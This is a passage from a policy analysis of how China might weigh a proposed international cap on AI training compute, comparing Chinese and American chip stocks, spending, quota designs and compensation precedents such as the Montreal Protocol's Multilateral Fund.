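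Washington has since made independence more valuable. American rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 bar data centres outside the United States from providing significant computing power to Chinese clients without a licence. An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues said overseas centres supplied about 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. Before the rules, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected that overseas capacity to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

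Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have responded by moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026). If Chinese chips take over more of the training that Chinese companies used to do abroad, a cap will strand more of the chips' value than the estimates for 2026 suggest. The episode also gives Beijing another reason to distrust any treaty that relies on American permission. The Heritage Foundation, an American conservative think tank, still believes that Beijing wants Nvidia out of the market in the long run but needs its chips for now, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* (2026).

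### What Chinese officials have said about limits

In its main official texts of 2025, China favoured more computing power. In July, Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI faced bottlenecks such as a shortage of chips, and proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, issued at the same conference, called for faster construction of computing infrastructure, including data centres. In September, a Chinese standards committee published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which included loss of human control among the risks. Beijing therefore acknowledged the danger that motivates a cap while calling for more of the computing power a cap would restrict.

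In June 2026 the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning described China's aim as an "open, equal-footed, just, and non-discriminatory environment for AI development", according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026).

In September, Chinese officials had to answer a more specific proposal. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with him. But Amodei also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry replied angrily. The foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would disrupt global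 AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

Guo was milder the next day, when a journalist asked about the slowdown and how China assessed the risks. He said that China puts equal emphasis on development and security, and that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control". He pointed to a third version of the safety framework, released that Monday, and named the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) also reports his view that no country or company could find effective solutions alone.

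In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, Chinese experts argued that Americans for and against an AI slowdown shared the aim of containing China. Before a meeting between Trump and Xi planned for later that month, Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that experts expected no agreement on a slowdown and that neither leader seemed interested in one.

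The bluntest rejection came on 2 December 2026 from Gao Wen of Pengcheng Laboratory, who also sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy. He told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that would hinder AI because of "one concern or another". He wanted regulation to make systems trustworthy instead. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports the remarks, citing the South China Morning Post. Gao is an adviser and does not speak for the government. But his laboratory helps to run the national computing network, so he knows the computing centres well and might be expected to mention the losses a cap would cause them, if anyone did.

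Neither Gao nor the ministries mentioned investment losses in these remarks. They objected to American dominance, unequal rules and limits on development. Their silence about money is weak evidence that the losses didn't matter to them, because governments seldom admit to a financial motive, and "development" could include the fortunes of Chinese chipmakers. Xi's 2025 criticism of duplicated computing projects would also make it awkward for officials to cite protecting those projects as a reason for refusing a cap.

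Most of the objections were to an American proposal that would have tightened export controls on China, so they do not show how Beijing would answer a treaty that bound both countries equally. But Gao's objection would apply to any cap. There is some official interest in the underlying risk, however. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, the Chinese chair of the senior officials' meeting said that members had reached an important consensus on AI, focused on safe deployment and responsible use (AsiaOne, *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*, 2026).

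Three American researchers, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), also found a basis for structured talks on loss of control when they met officials, researchers and company representatives in Shanghai and Beijing in April. In *Ahead of Beijing*, they do not claim that anyone they met supported a limit on training. A government worried mainly about its investments would probably ask for compensation or a long transition, while Chinese officials have publicly asked for chips, equal treatment and a role for the United Nations.

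## How China's loss compares with America's

Chinese officials have objected more to unequal rules than to lost money, so Beijing would probably compare China's losses under a cap with America's. American companies would lose far more money, but China's chip factories could end up permanently behind Taiwan's, depending on the cap's terms.

### Why the rival's loss matters

Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains. In 1988 Joseph Grieco expressed it as a formula:

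U = V − k × (W − V)

U is a state's overall judgement of a deal, V is what the deal is worth to that state, W is what it is worth to the rival, and k is how much weight the state gives to the gap between V and W.

Suppose a cap costs China $4 billion and the United States $40 billion, and k is 0.2. Then U = −4 − 0.2 × (−40 + 4) = 3.2, so China would accept a loss because the United States loses more. If instead both countries gain from a safer world, the United States by 30 and China by 10, and k is 0.6, then U = 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −2, and China would refuse a treaty that made it better off.

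A treaty that fixed China in second place would resemble the second example, because the United States would keep its advantage for as long as the treaty lasted. Scher and colleagues at MIRI think that could be decades.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of capital ships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Japan accepted, partly because it could not have afforded a building race with America. But many of its naval officers resented the ratio, and Japan gave notice in 1934 and left two years later.

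### New chips each year

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026 and Nvidia the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would therefore be just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and only 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty most favourable to Huawei. Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is much weaker.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) makes a similar estimate. It puts Huawei's computing power at 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, even though it assumes that Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026, half a million more than Epoch AI expects.

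Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, which would be roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. The drop from 4 percent to 1 percent reflects the loss of foreign memory, but Chinese factories are improving. Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM alone is only about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's, so that share would double in two years. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for much inference, the share would rise from 1.4 to 3.2 percent.

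Smuggling would not close the gap either. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supplied in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

These comparisons cover one company on each side. They leave out Chinese designers such as Cambricon, and also Google, which designs its own accelerators.

### The computing power each country already holds

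Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from 5 to 15 percent, mostly because they count different things.

| Source | China's share or total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Just over 5% of the world total, or about 1 million H100-equivalents | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought legally |
| Official figure, end of 2025 | About 1.6 million | All AI chips in the country |
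| ChinaTalk, 2026 | 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million | Legal, smuggled and Chinese-made chips, plus chips rented abroad |
| Europe 2031 | About 11% | Chips measured by the electricity they draw |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | 15% | Performance of large clusters, by location |

The first figure, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Smuggling alone had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, though the true number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

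ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents: 460,000 imported legally, 452,000 smuggled, 904,000 made in China and about 1,026,000 that Chinese companies rent in other countries. A companion article estimated how much computing China's AI companies would need for their work and also arrived at 2.8 million, though with more guesswork.

ChinaTalk's total falls to 1.8 million without the rented chips. Adding the smuggled chips raises Epoch AI's total from 1 million to about 1.7 million, and the official figure is 1.6 million. China therefore probably had somewhat under 2 million H100-equivalents within its borders at the end of 2025. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk took many of its sales figures from Epoch AI.

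About 20 million had been sold worldwide, of which Epoch AI thinks about 16 million were running. The five largest American data-centre companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the total, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about 5 million, more than the top of ChinaTalk's range for all of China. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, by Carnegie Endowment researchers Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), puts the American advantage at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1.

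### Spending in 2026

Company results for 2026 show a similar ratio. The table gives capital spending (money spent on equipment and buildings) in billions of dollars. The American figures come from Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*, a blog that compiles the companies' results.

| Company | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 55 | 79 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 45 | 51 |
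| Microsoft | about 41 | about 45 |
| Meta | 31 | 35 |
| **Four American companies** | **about 172** | **210** |
| Tencent | 8 | 12 |
| Alibaba | 10 | 8 |
| **Two Chinese companies** | **18** | **20** |

Microsoft's figures are the total minus the other three. The Chinese figures use the exchange rate in 第一财经's *阿里最新财报* (2026), which converts Alibaba's 50.5 billion yuan to $7.5 billion. 东方财富网's *腾讯：第三季度资本开支达814.33亿元* (2026) puts Tencent's third-quarter spending at 81.4 billion yuan, more than it spent in all of 2025. BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) gives 53 billion yuan for the second quarter.

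The four American companies spent about ten times as much as the two Chinese ones in both quarters. These figures leave out ByteDance because it is unlisted and publishes no comparable results, so the true ratio is somewhat lower. However, BOFIT cites an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that American companies also invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese companies did in 2025.

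The four American companies together expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, and all expect to spend more in 2027. Tencent expects its spending to stay near its peak through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Much of its recent spending was prepayment for equipment under long-term contracts. Alibaba has announced a three-year plan to spend more than 380 billion yuan, or about $57 billion, while Amazon's cloud business spent $51 billion in the third quarter.

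Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors in November that changes in computing policy around the world might lead the company to lower its long-term computing targets and total investment, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). He also expected new export controls to affect Alibaba's products in 2027.

The American rule of 19 November on renting computing power to Chinese clients also covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, says exporters now also need licences to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. BIS (2026), the American agency that issued the rule, said the aim was to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

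Rented chips make up more than a third of ChinaTalk's total, so this rule could take more computing power from Chinese companies than a limit on training runs would. The cap would not be the cause of any such loss.

Investors also lost money in the autumn of 2026, when no treaty was in prospect. Amazon's shares fell on 29 October because investors' concern about its AI spending outweighed their enthusiasm for its cloud growth, according to *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026). In Hong Kong, the Hang Seng Tech Index, which includes Alibaba and Tencent, fell below 4,000 points on 21 October and below 3,800 the next day, according to headlines in 第一财经.

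A fair estimate of what a cap would cost either country has to start from prices after these falls. Share prices are only a rough guide to the value of the chips, because they also reflect how much the companies borrow and how long the spending takes to pay off. The four American companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell 70 percent in a year even as their cloud businesses grew.

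### Why a cap might favour China

American companies have much more money in AI hardware, so a training limit would cost them more. Alphabet put about 65 percent of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment. If the same share applied to the roughly $730 billion that the four companies will spend in 2026, and a training limit stranded 13 percent of the hardware's value, as in the base case for Huawei's chips, then

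730 × 0.65 × 0.13 ≈ $62 billion

That is about fifteen times the $4 billion estimated earlier for all the accelerators installed in China, and it covers only one year of purchases. Amazon's spending on warehouses probably inflates the figure, but it may also understate America's loss because American labs do much more of their training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

American companies have also promised to buy far more. At the end of September, Alphabet alone had commitments of $924 billion for computing capacity, components and energy, about nine times the three phases of the Big Fund combined. These commitments are contracts with suppliers, unlike the unpaid part of Phase III, so under a cap Alphabet would have to renegotiate them or find other uses for what it had bought.

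A limit on each run would also take away much of the benefit of having more chips. A lab with ten times the hardware can now train a model with ten times as much computation. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, an American lab with a million chips and a Chinese lab with a few thousand could train equally large models. Scher and colleagues accept this consequence, listing "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" among their draft's disadvantages, along with costs to industry and financial markets.

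American labs would give up a fairly short lead. One estimate is that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. BOFIT cites an Epoch AI comparison that put Chinese models about seven months behind. But American labs could keep running the stronger models they had already trained.

American companies would also keep their advantage in inference. Ten times as many chips can run roughly ten times as many copies of a model, and in an economy that relied on AI agents, that might matter more than who trained the largest model. Phillips-Robins and Tan argue that greater total computing power supports more research and more customers, and gives Washington more influence over how people use AI. A training limit would reduce the research advantage but leave most of the advantage in customers and influence.

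### Why a cap might fix China in second place

The comparison changes if the treaty also bans chip research, as Article VIII of MIRI's draft would. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at 5- to 7-nanometre-class processes until at least the end of the decade, because China's own advanced lithography machines are unlikely to be ready before then. A research ban could keep SMIC there for as long as the treaty lasted, and TSMC would then keep its lead of about two to one in transistor density.

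Until 2030, though, the ban might help China. Epoch AI expects that without a ban, Nvidia would pull further ahead by stacking layers. Nvidia's Feynman chip, due in 2028, would fit more than 500 million transistors above each square millimetre, compared with 137 million for Huawei's chip of that year. A ban signed in 2027 that also bound Taiwan would freeze the density gap at about two to one, instead of letting it grow to nearly four to one.

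Epoch AI's breakdown of the gap in total output allows a similar estimate. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte of memory. Multiplying the two gives a gap of nearly 200 to 1. By 2028 Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 and the computing gap to grow to 9, for a total of about 100 to 1. If a research ban kept the computing gap at 2.7 while China's memory makers expanded as forecast, the result would be

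11 × 2.7 ≈ 30

Nvidia would then make about 30 times as much as Huawei instead of 100 times.

This calculation assumes the treaty would let Chinese memory makers keep catching up, but a strict reading of the research ban would not allow that. Memory is also what Beijing most wants. Patel and colleagues noted that China asked Washington in trade talks to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

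The argument against the ban is strongest after 2030, when Chinese output could be growing quickly. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, more than ten times its expected output in 2028. This case assumes that by the end of 2030 China starts 2 million wafers of ordinary and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) a month and uses 30 percent of them for HBM. It also assumes a chip whose specifications Huawei has not published. Some other forecasts put the total at 1.4 million wafers a month, which would reduce Huawei's output to about 8 to 13 million H100-equivalents if the other assumptions held.

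Even the optimistic figure is only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. That output would still give China a large supply of AI chips that no foreign government could cut off. Huawei also hopes stacking will give its chips the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

Export controls have left this route partly open because they don't cover most of the tools for bonding two layers together. Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, made about 27 percent of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent in the fourth quarter. A research ban would therefore stop work that American controls currently allow.

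If a treaty lasted five years, China might well be better off, because its chips would probably have fallen further behind in that time anyway. If it lasted for decades, China would give up its best chance of catching up. Beijing's view would depend on how likely it thought China was to catch up, and its spending on factories and tools suggests it is more optimistic than Epoch AI.

### Two ways to divide a production quota

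A production quota directly raises the question of how the countries rank, because negotiators have to decide how many chips each may make. They could divide the total in proportion to the chips each country already has, or give both the same amount.

Suppose the United States has 16 million H100-equivalents and China has 2 million, which is close to the estimates above. Chips last four years, and a quarter of the original stock retires each year. The treaty allows 4.5 million new chips a year in total, just enough to replace those that retire. Quotas proportional to existing stock would give the United States 4 million a year and China 0.5 million. Equal quotas would give each country 2.25 million. The table shows the stocks in millions, with the United States first.

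| Years after signing | Quota by existing stock | Equal quotas | Equal quotas, but China can make only 1.4 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 and 2 | 16 and 2 | 16 and 2 |
| 1 | 16 and 2 | 14.3 and 3.8 | 14.3 and 2.9 |
| 2 | 16 and 2 | 12.5 and 5.5 | 12.5 and 3.8 |
| 3 | 16 and 2 | 10.8 and 7.3 | 10.8 and 4.7 |
| 4 | 16 and 2 | 9 and 9 | 9 and 5.6 |

Quotas based on existing stock would keep the American advantage at eight to one indefinitely. Equal quotas would end it within four years, provided China could fill its share. The last column uses a rough estimate of all Chinese production in 2026, based on Huawei's output and its expected market share. On that estimate, the ratio would still fall to 1.6 to 1.

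American companies would lose almost half their computing power under equal quotas, so Washington would probably reject them. The quota in MIRI's draft is meant mainly for replacing old chips and seems closer to one based on existing stock. American politicians already think about chip exports in terms of the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. Phillips-Robins and Tan propose keeping the American advantage at around 8 or 9 to 1. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wants Washington to approve chip sales to China only while the advantage is at least 10 to 1.

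A quota based on existing stock would also give both governments reasons to argue about how to count. If the world quota were 4.5 million H100-equivalents a year, a 5 percent share would give China 225,000 and a 15 percent share 675,000. China's share would be larger if negotiators counted electricity, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts this way and gives China about 11 percent. Counting smuggled chips would also raise China's share, but Beijing would have to admit to having them. Chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia would count towards China's share only if negotiators went by who uses a chip, and the new American rule may soon reduce the number rented there.

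Under either quota, China would fall far short of the 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in the optimistic forecast for 2030. If the quotas were equal, Beijing could at least tell its chipmakers that the United States had accepted the same limit.

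## Treaty terms that would shrink the loss

Negotiators could also reduce China's loss by changing when a cap starts, what it permits and who pays for it. Most of these changes would weaken the treaty's protection, because they would leave more computing power available for a dangerous training run.

### What MIRI's draft offers owners

The main incentive in MIRI's draft treaty is that members could keep making and using AI chips under monitoring. Scher and colleagues count this as a reason to join because members would not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty.

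According to one of the draft's notes, the US government could take control of private chip clusters under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which allows it to take private property for public use if it pays the owner. An appendix suggests that governments could buy chips, or offer subsidised electricity to owners who move their chips into monitored facilities. These programmes would probably help mostly with clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or fewer, according to the appendix, so they would do little for the owner of a large training cluster.

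The Takings Clause would not protect a Chinese company, and it might not protect many American ones either. Owners would keep their chips under a training limit, and American courts seldom order compensation for a rule that slightly reduces a property's value.

The draft has no fund for Chinese owners, and China would help pay for the technical body, because members of the Executive Council finance its regular budget. A post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes technical help and cost-sharing for poorer members, but it includes China among the founding members that would do much of the early monitoring, when monitoring costs most.

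### A phase-in matched to the life of the chips

A phase-in would let owners keep training above the limit for a few years with chips they had bought before a set date. The limit would apply to newer chips immediately. The table shows, in billions of dollars, how this would reduce the roughly $4 billion loss on the accelerators installed in China, assuming that chips earn the same amount in each of four years and ignoring discounting.

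| Delay for existing chips | Loss if purchases had been steady | Loss if purchases had grown 60% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 year | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 years | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 years | 0 | 0 |

A three-year delay would therefore remove about 85 to 90 percent of the loss, but it would seriously weaken the cap. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, slightly more than the estimated training compute of Moonshot's Kimi K3. To have the same effect as an immediate cap, the delayed limit would have to start 27 times lower.

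A delay could also hurt the chips' owners. If a lab used the extra years to train a model that was dangerous even to run, governments would have to restrict inference too, and the chips would lose their best permitted use.

Negotiators could instead lower the limit in steps. It might start at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and fall to a third of its level each year, reaching about 10²⁴ after three years. A run the size of Kimi K3's would be legal in the first year. If algorithms improved at the usual pace, the most capable model anyone could legally train would stay at about the same level throughout. MIRI would probably object to starting so high, because Scher and colleagues want a wide margin below any dangerous level. American labs would probably object too, because the starting limit would restrict their largest runs.

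The draft's phase-in applies to monitoring. Inspectors would start on the first day with clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, whose owners have the most to lose. They would reach clusters above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and finish within two years.

### Keeping converted clusters running

The $4 billion estimate assumes that owners can move two thirds of their training work to inference or smaller runs. They can do this only if inspectors can verify what the chips are doing, because otherwise the chips must stay off.

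A long shutdown could cost owners more than the training limit would. At Huawei's prices, China's installed accelerators would cost about $30 billion new. To repay that over four years at a 6 percent discount rate, they would have to earn about $8.7 billion a year. If inspectors kept all of them off for six months, the owners would lose about $4.3 billion.

Preparing early would avoid much of this loss without weakening the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments train inspectors and install tamper-proof cameras and bandwidth limiters before the treaty starts.

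A converted cluster could go back to training if Beijing expelled the inspectors. Slower links would make this harder, but Chinese owners would resist them because they also make the cluster less valuable. Military and intelligence agencies in both countries would probably resist foreign inspectors altogether. For sensitive sites, the draft allows more automatic monitoring and less physical access, though Scher and colleagues concede that other members might find this unfair.

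### Replacement chips and exempt models

The production quota in MIRI's draft would let factories replace ageing chips, which would preserve part of the market for Ascend chips. How much it preserved would depend on whether it counted chips or H100-equivalents. Huawei expects its Ascend 960 to perform twice as well as the 950. If the quota counted chips, Chinese owners could replace each 950 with a 960 and double their computing power. If it counted H100-equivalents, total computing power would stay the same, but Huawei could sell only half as many 960s. Beijing would probably prefer to count chips, and anyone worried about a secret or sudden training run would prefer H100-equivalents.

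The draft would treat broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction, and would bar owners from salvaging or reselling the parts without permission. China is short of high-bandwidth memory, so permission to recover it from retired chips under supervision could be valuable if technicians can remove it intact.

Under the draft, monitoring of a plant ends once the technical body has overseen its conversion from AI chips to other products. An SMIC line that switched from Ascend dies to phone chips could therefore be free of inspection, although Washington might worry that SMIC would switch it back.

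Exemptions would let some training continue above the limit. The draft lists self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, and the technical body could also presume approval for such projects between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Industrial models are not listed, but the head of the technical body could add them, subject to an American or Chinese veto.

Exemptions would probably save owners little. The base estimate of the loss on one year of Huawei chips is $1.6 billion, which would fall to about $1.3 billion if exempt models took up a fifth of the training work that could not be moved elsewhere. The safety risk could outweigh that saving. A model that reads medical papers and answers doctors' questions needs much the same training as a general chatbot, so a lab could label a general model as a medical one. Inspectors would see the code and data, but a presumption of approval would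 press them to accept the label. Beijing would probably want the exempt categories written into the treaty, so that Washington could not veto exemptions case by case.

### Foreign chips and rented computing power

The draft's presumption in favour of chip sales between members would help Chinese buyers of Nvidia chips but hurt Huawei. It would also put more computing power inside China, where Beijing could seize it if China left the treaty. American politicians who want to keep a lead of at least 10 to 1 would object, and Beijing might not welcome the chips either, judging by its treatment of the H200.

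Renting chips would be safer. Before the American rule of November 2026, Chinese companies were renting about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad, almost half the 2.2 million installed in China. Chips with the same capacity would cost about $14 billion at Huawei's prices, more than three times the estimated loss from a training limit. China would gain less than that because the companies would still pay rent, but lifting the rule could offset much of the loss.

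The rented chips would stay in monitored data centres outside China, so Beijing could not take them if it withdrew. Keeping them there also makes the offer less attractive to Beijing, because Washington could cut off access. The MIRI proposal would similarly give all members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses.

### The fund that paid China to close its CFC plants

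The best precedent for paying owners directly is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The most widely used were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), found in refrigerators, air conditioners and foams. China at first refused to join. The treaty already gave developing countries ten more years than rich ones to stop using the main chemicals, but they also wanted money.

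In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries would pay the extra costs of phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals. China and India ratified only on condition that the members raised the interim fund from $160 million to $240 million, according to *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (Kelly, 2004). By July 2009 China had received $851 million, a third of all the fund's money, according to *The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund*, a master's report (Tieszen, 2010). The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them another incentive to join.

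The payment for the CFC factories themselves was much smaller. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Eleventh Meeting of the Parties* (1999) describes an agreement that would pay China $150 million over ten years to close all its CFC production capacity. China made about 50,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1997, weighted by the damage they do to ozone, so the payment was roughly $3 for each kilogram of yearly output.

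The World Bank, which ran the wider project, paid out money only as companies met their targets (World Bank 2014). Companies bid for contracts each year, and those that asked for the least money per kilogram won. Inspectors then verified that the winners had dismantled the old equipment. China closed its last six CFC plants in July 2007, two and a half years early. The World Bank puts the wider project's grants, which covered ten sectors, at $440 million, but its project page, *CN ODS IV PHASE OUT PRJ*, lists $350 million.

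Some owners received no money. UNIDO's *Tobacco Sector Plan for CFC-11 Phase-out in China* (2004), a report by the UN's industrial development agency, describes 12 production lines that used a CFC to expand tobacco. The project dismantled nine that were eligible for support. Chinese authorities forced the other three to close without compensation from the fund.

The closures did not fully hold. From about 2013, emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 rose by around 13,000 tonnes a year. Scientists reported the rise in 2018, and investigators traced much of it to illegal production and use in China's foam industry. Beijing then cracked down. As with air pollution, the ozone layer could survive a few years of cheating, but a compute cap might not.

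### The steel and coal closures

In 2016 Beijing set aside 100 billion yuan of its own money over two years to help close excess steel and coal capacity, mainly by supporting workers who lost their jobs. Officials expected the cuts to affect about 1.8 million workers, which works out at about 56,000 yuan each. Local governments and state companies received more if they closed more capacity or had more workers to resettle.

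By 2018, two years early, China had reached its target of closing 150 million tonnes of steel capacity. Yet crude steel output rose from about 808 million tonnes in 2016 to 928 million in 2018, partly because official figures had previously missed output from illegal furnaces. Many of the closed plants had not been running, and Greenpeace estimated that nearly three quarters of the steel capacity closed in 2016 was already idle.

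The steel and coal fund shows that Beijing can pay for large-scale closures without foreign help. It is a weaker model for chips, because the money was mostly for workers and chipmaking employs relatively few. SMIC had about 20,000 employees in 2023, and supporting all of them at 56,000 yuan each would cost about 1.1 billion yuan, or $160 million.

### Whether a chip fund could work the same way

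The table compares the payments with two losses estimated in earlier sections: $4 billion from a training limit on installed chips, and up to $15 billion for Phase III of the Big Fund under a ban on chip research. The ozone payments are not adjusted for inflation, so they would be worth more in today's dollars.

| Payment | Amount | Share of the $4 billion loss | Share of the $15 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
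| CFC factories, agreed in 1999 | $150 million | 4% | 1% |
| All ozone payments to China by July 2009 | $851 million | 21% | 6% |
| Steel and coal, from 2016 | About $15 billion | Nearly four times the loss | About equal |

A $4 billion fund to cover the training limit would be several times larger than everything the Multilateral Fund had paid China by 2009. But Beijing could easily pay Chinese owners itself, with about a quarter of what it set aside for steel and coal, so it would want foreign money for reasons of fairness or bargaining.

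China appealed to fairness in the ozone talks, arguing that rich countries had caused most of the damage. Developing countries qualified for help if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year. A similar per-person test for computing power would also favour China, which has roughly 1.6 H100-equivalents for every thousand people, compared with about 47 in the United States. But Congress would be very unlikely to send money to Alibaba or Huawei, whose products compete with American ones.

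CFC factories were also much easier to give up than AI chips. Companies could replace CFCs at modest cost, and the chemicals were not central to any economy. China could close its plants because it had developed alternatives, according to a 2007 statement republished by Global Policy Forum. Training a frontier model has no comparable substitute. CFC plants had little military value, while both governments regard advanced AI as important to their armed forces. A payment could compensate Alibaba for lost income, but it would not replace the security Beijing expects from its own AI industry.

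Compensating chip owners would be easier in one respect than compensating the owners of CFC plants, who had to dismantle their plants. Chip owners can still use their chips for inference, so a fund would have to cover only part of the chips' value.

The bidding system would also need changes. Every tonne of a given CFC does the same damage, so it made sense to pay whoever would stop for the least money. With chips, the cheapest offers would come from owners of old or idle machines that nobody was using to train large models. A chip fund would have to pay more for large clusters with fast links, because those are the most important to control.

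### The incentive to build more before signing

Compensation can encourage the investment that a treaty is meant to limit. Suppose a data centre costs 100 million yuan to build and would be worth 110 million without a cap and 60 million with one. A company that expected a cap would not build it. But if a fund promised to pay the 50 million difference, the company would receive 110 million either way and would build it. Under a cap, the country would then have spent 100 million on something worth 60 million.

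This is a realistic worry in China, where Shaanxi built data centres in the hope of being made a hub. Payments for idle capacity would strengthen the temptation to overbuild. In 2013 the Multilateral Fund agreed to pay China up to $380 million to stop making HCFCs, the chemicals that had replaced many CFCs, by 2030. The agreement also required China to retire unused factories, according to UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013). Closing idle plants prevents their owners from restarting them, but compensating the owners makes it less risky to build too many.

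IISD (2013), a sustainable development research institute, reports that the 2013 agreement also barred factories receiving money from switching to making HCFCs as an industrial raw material, a use the treaty does not control. Without that rule, an owner could have taken the payment and kept selling HCFCs. For the same reason, a chip fund would need to deduct what owners could earn from inference from its payments.

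The usual protection against overbuilding is a cut-off date in the past, so that the fund would pay only for chips and buildings that existed before negotiations became likely. Chip makers' sales records, which Scher and colleagues already want inspectors to examine, would help establish when an owner bought each chip. Beijing would resist a date too far back, because sales have grown so fast that it would exclude most Chinese accelerators.

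Owners could not add many chips quickly, since Huawei cannot fill its existing orders, but Beijing could admit the H200s that were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026. If there really were 600,000 of them, China's computing capacity would rise by more than a quarter within weeks. That would matter most if negotiators based production quotas on existing stock, because China could then keep replacing every chip it had at the cut-off date. Such quotas would reward early building for as long as the treaty lasted, whereas a compensation fund would pay only once.
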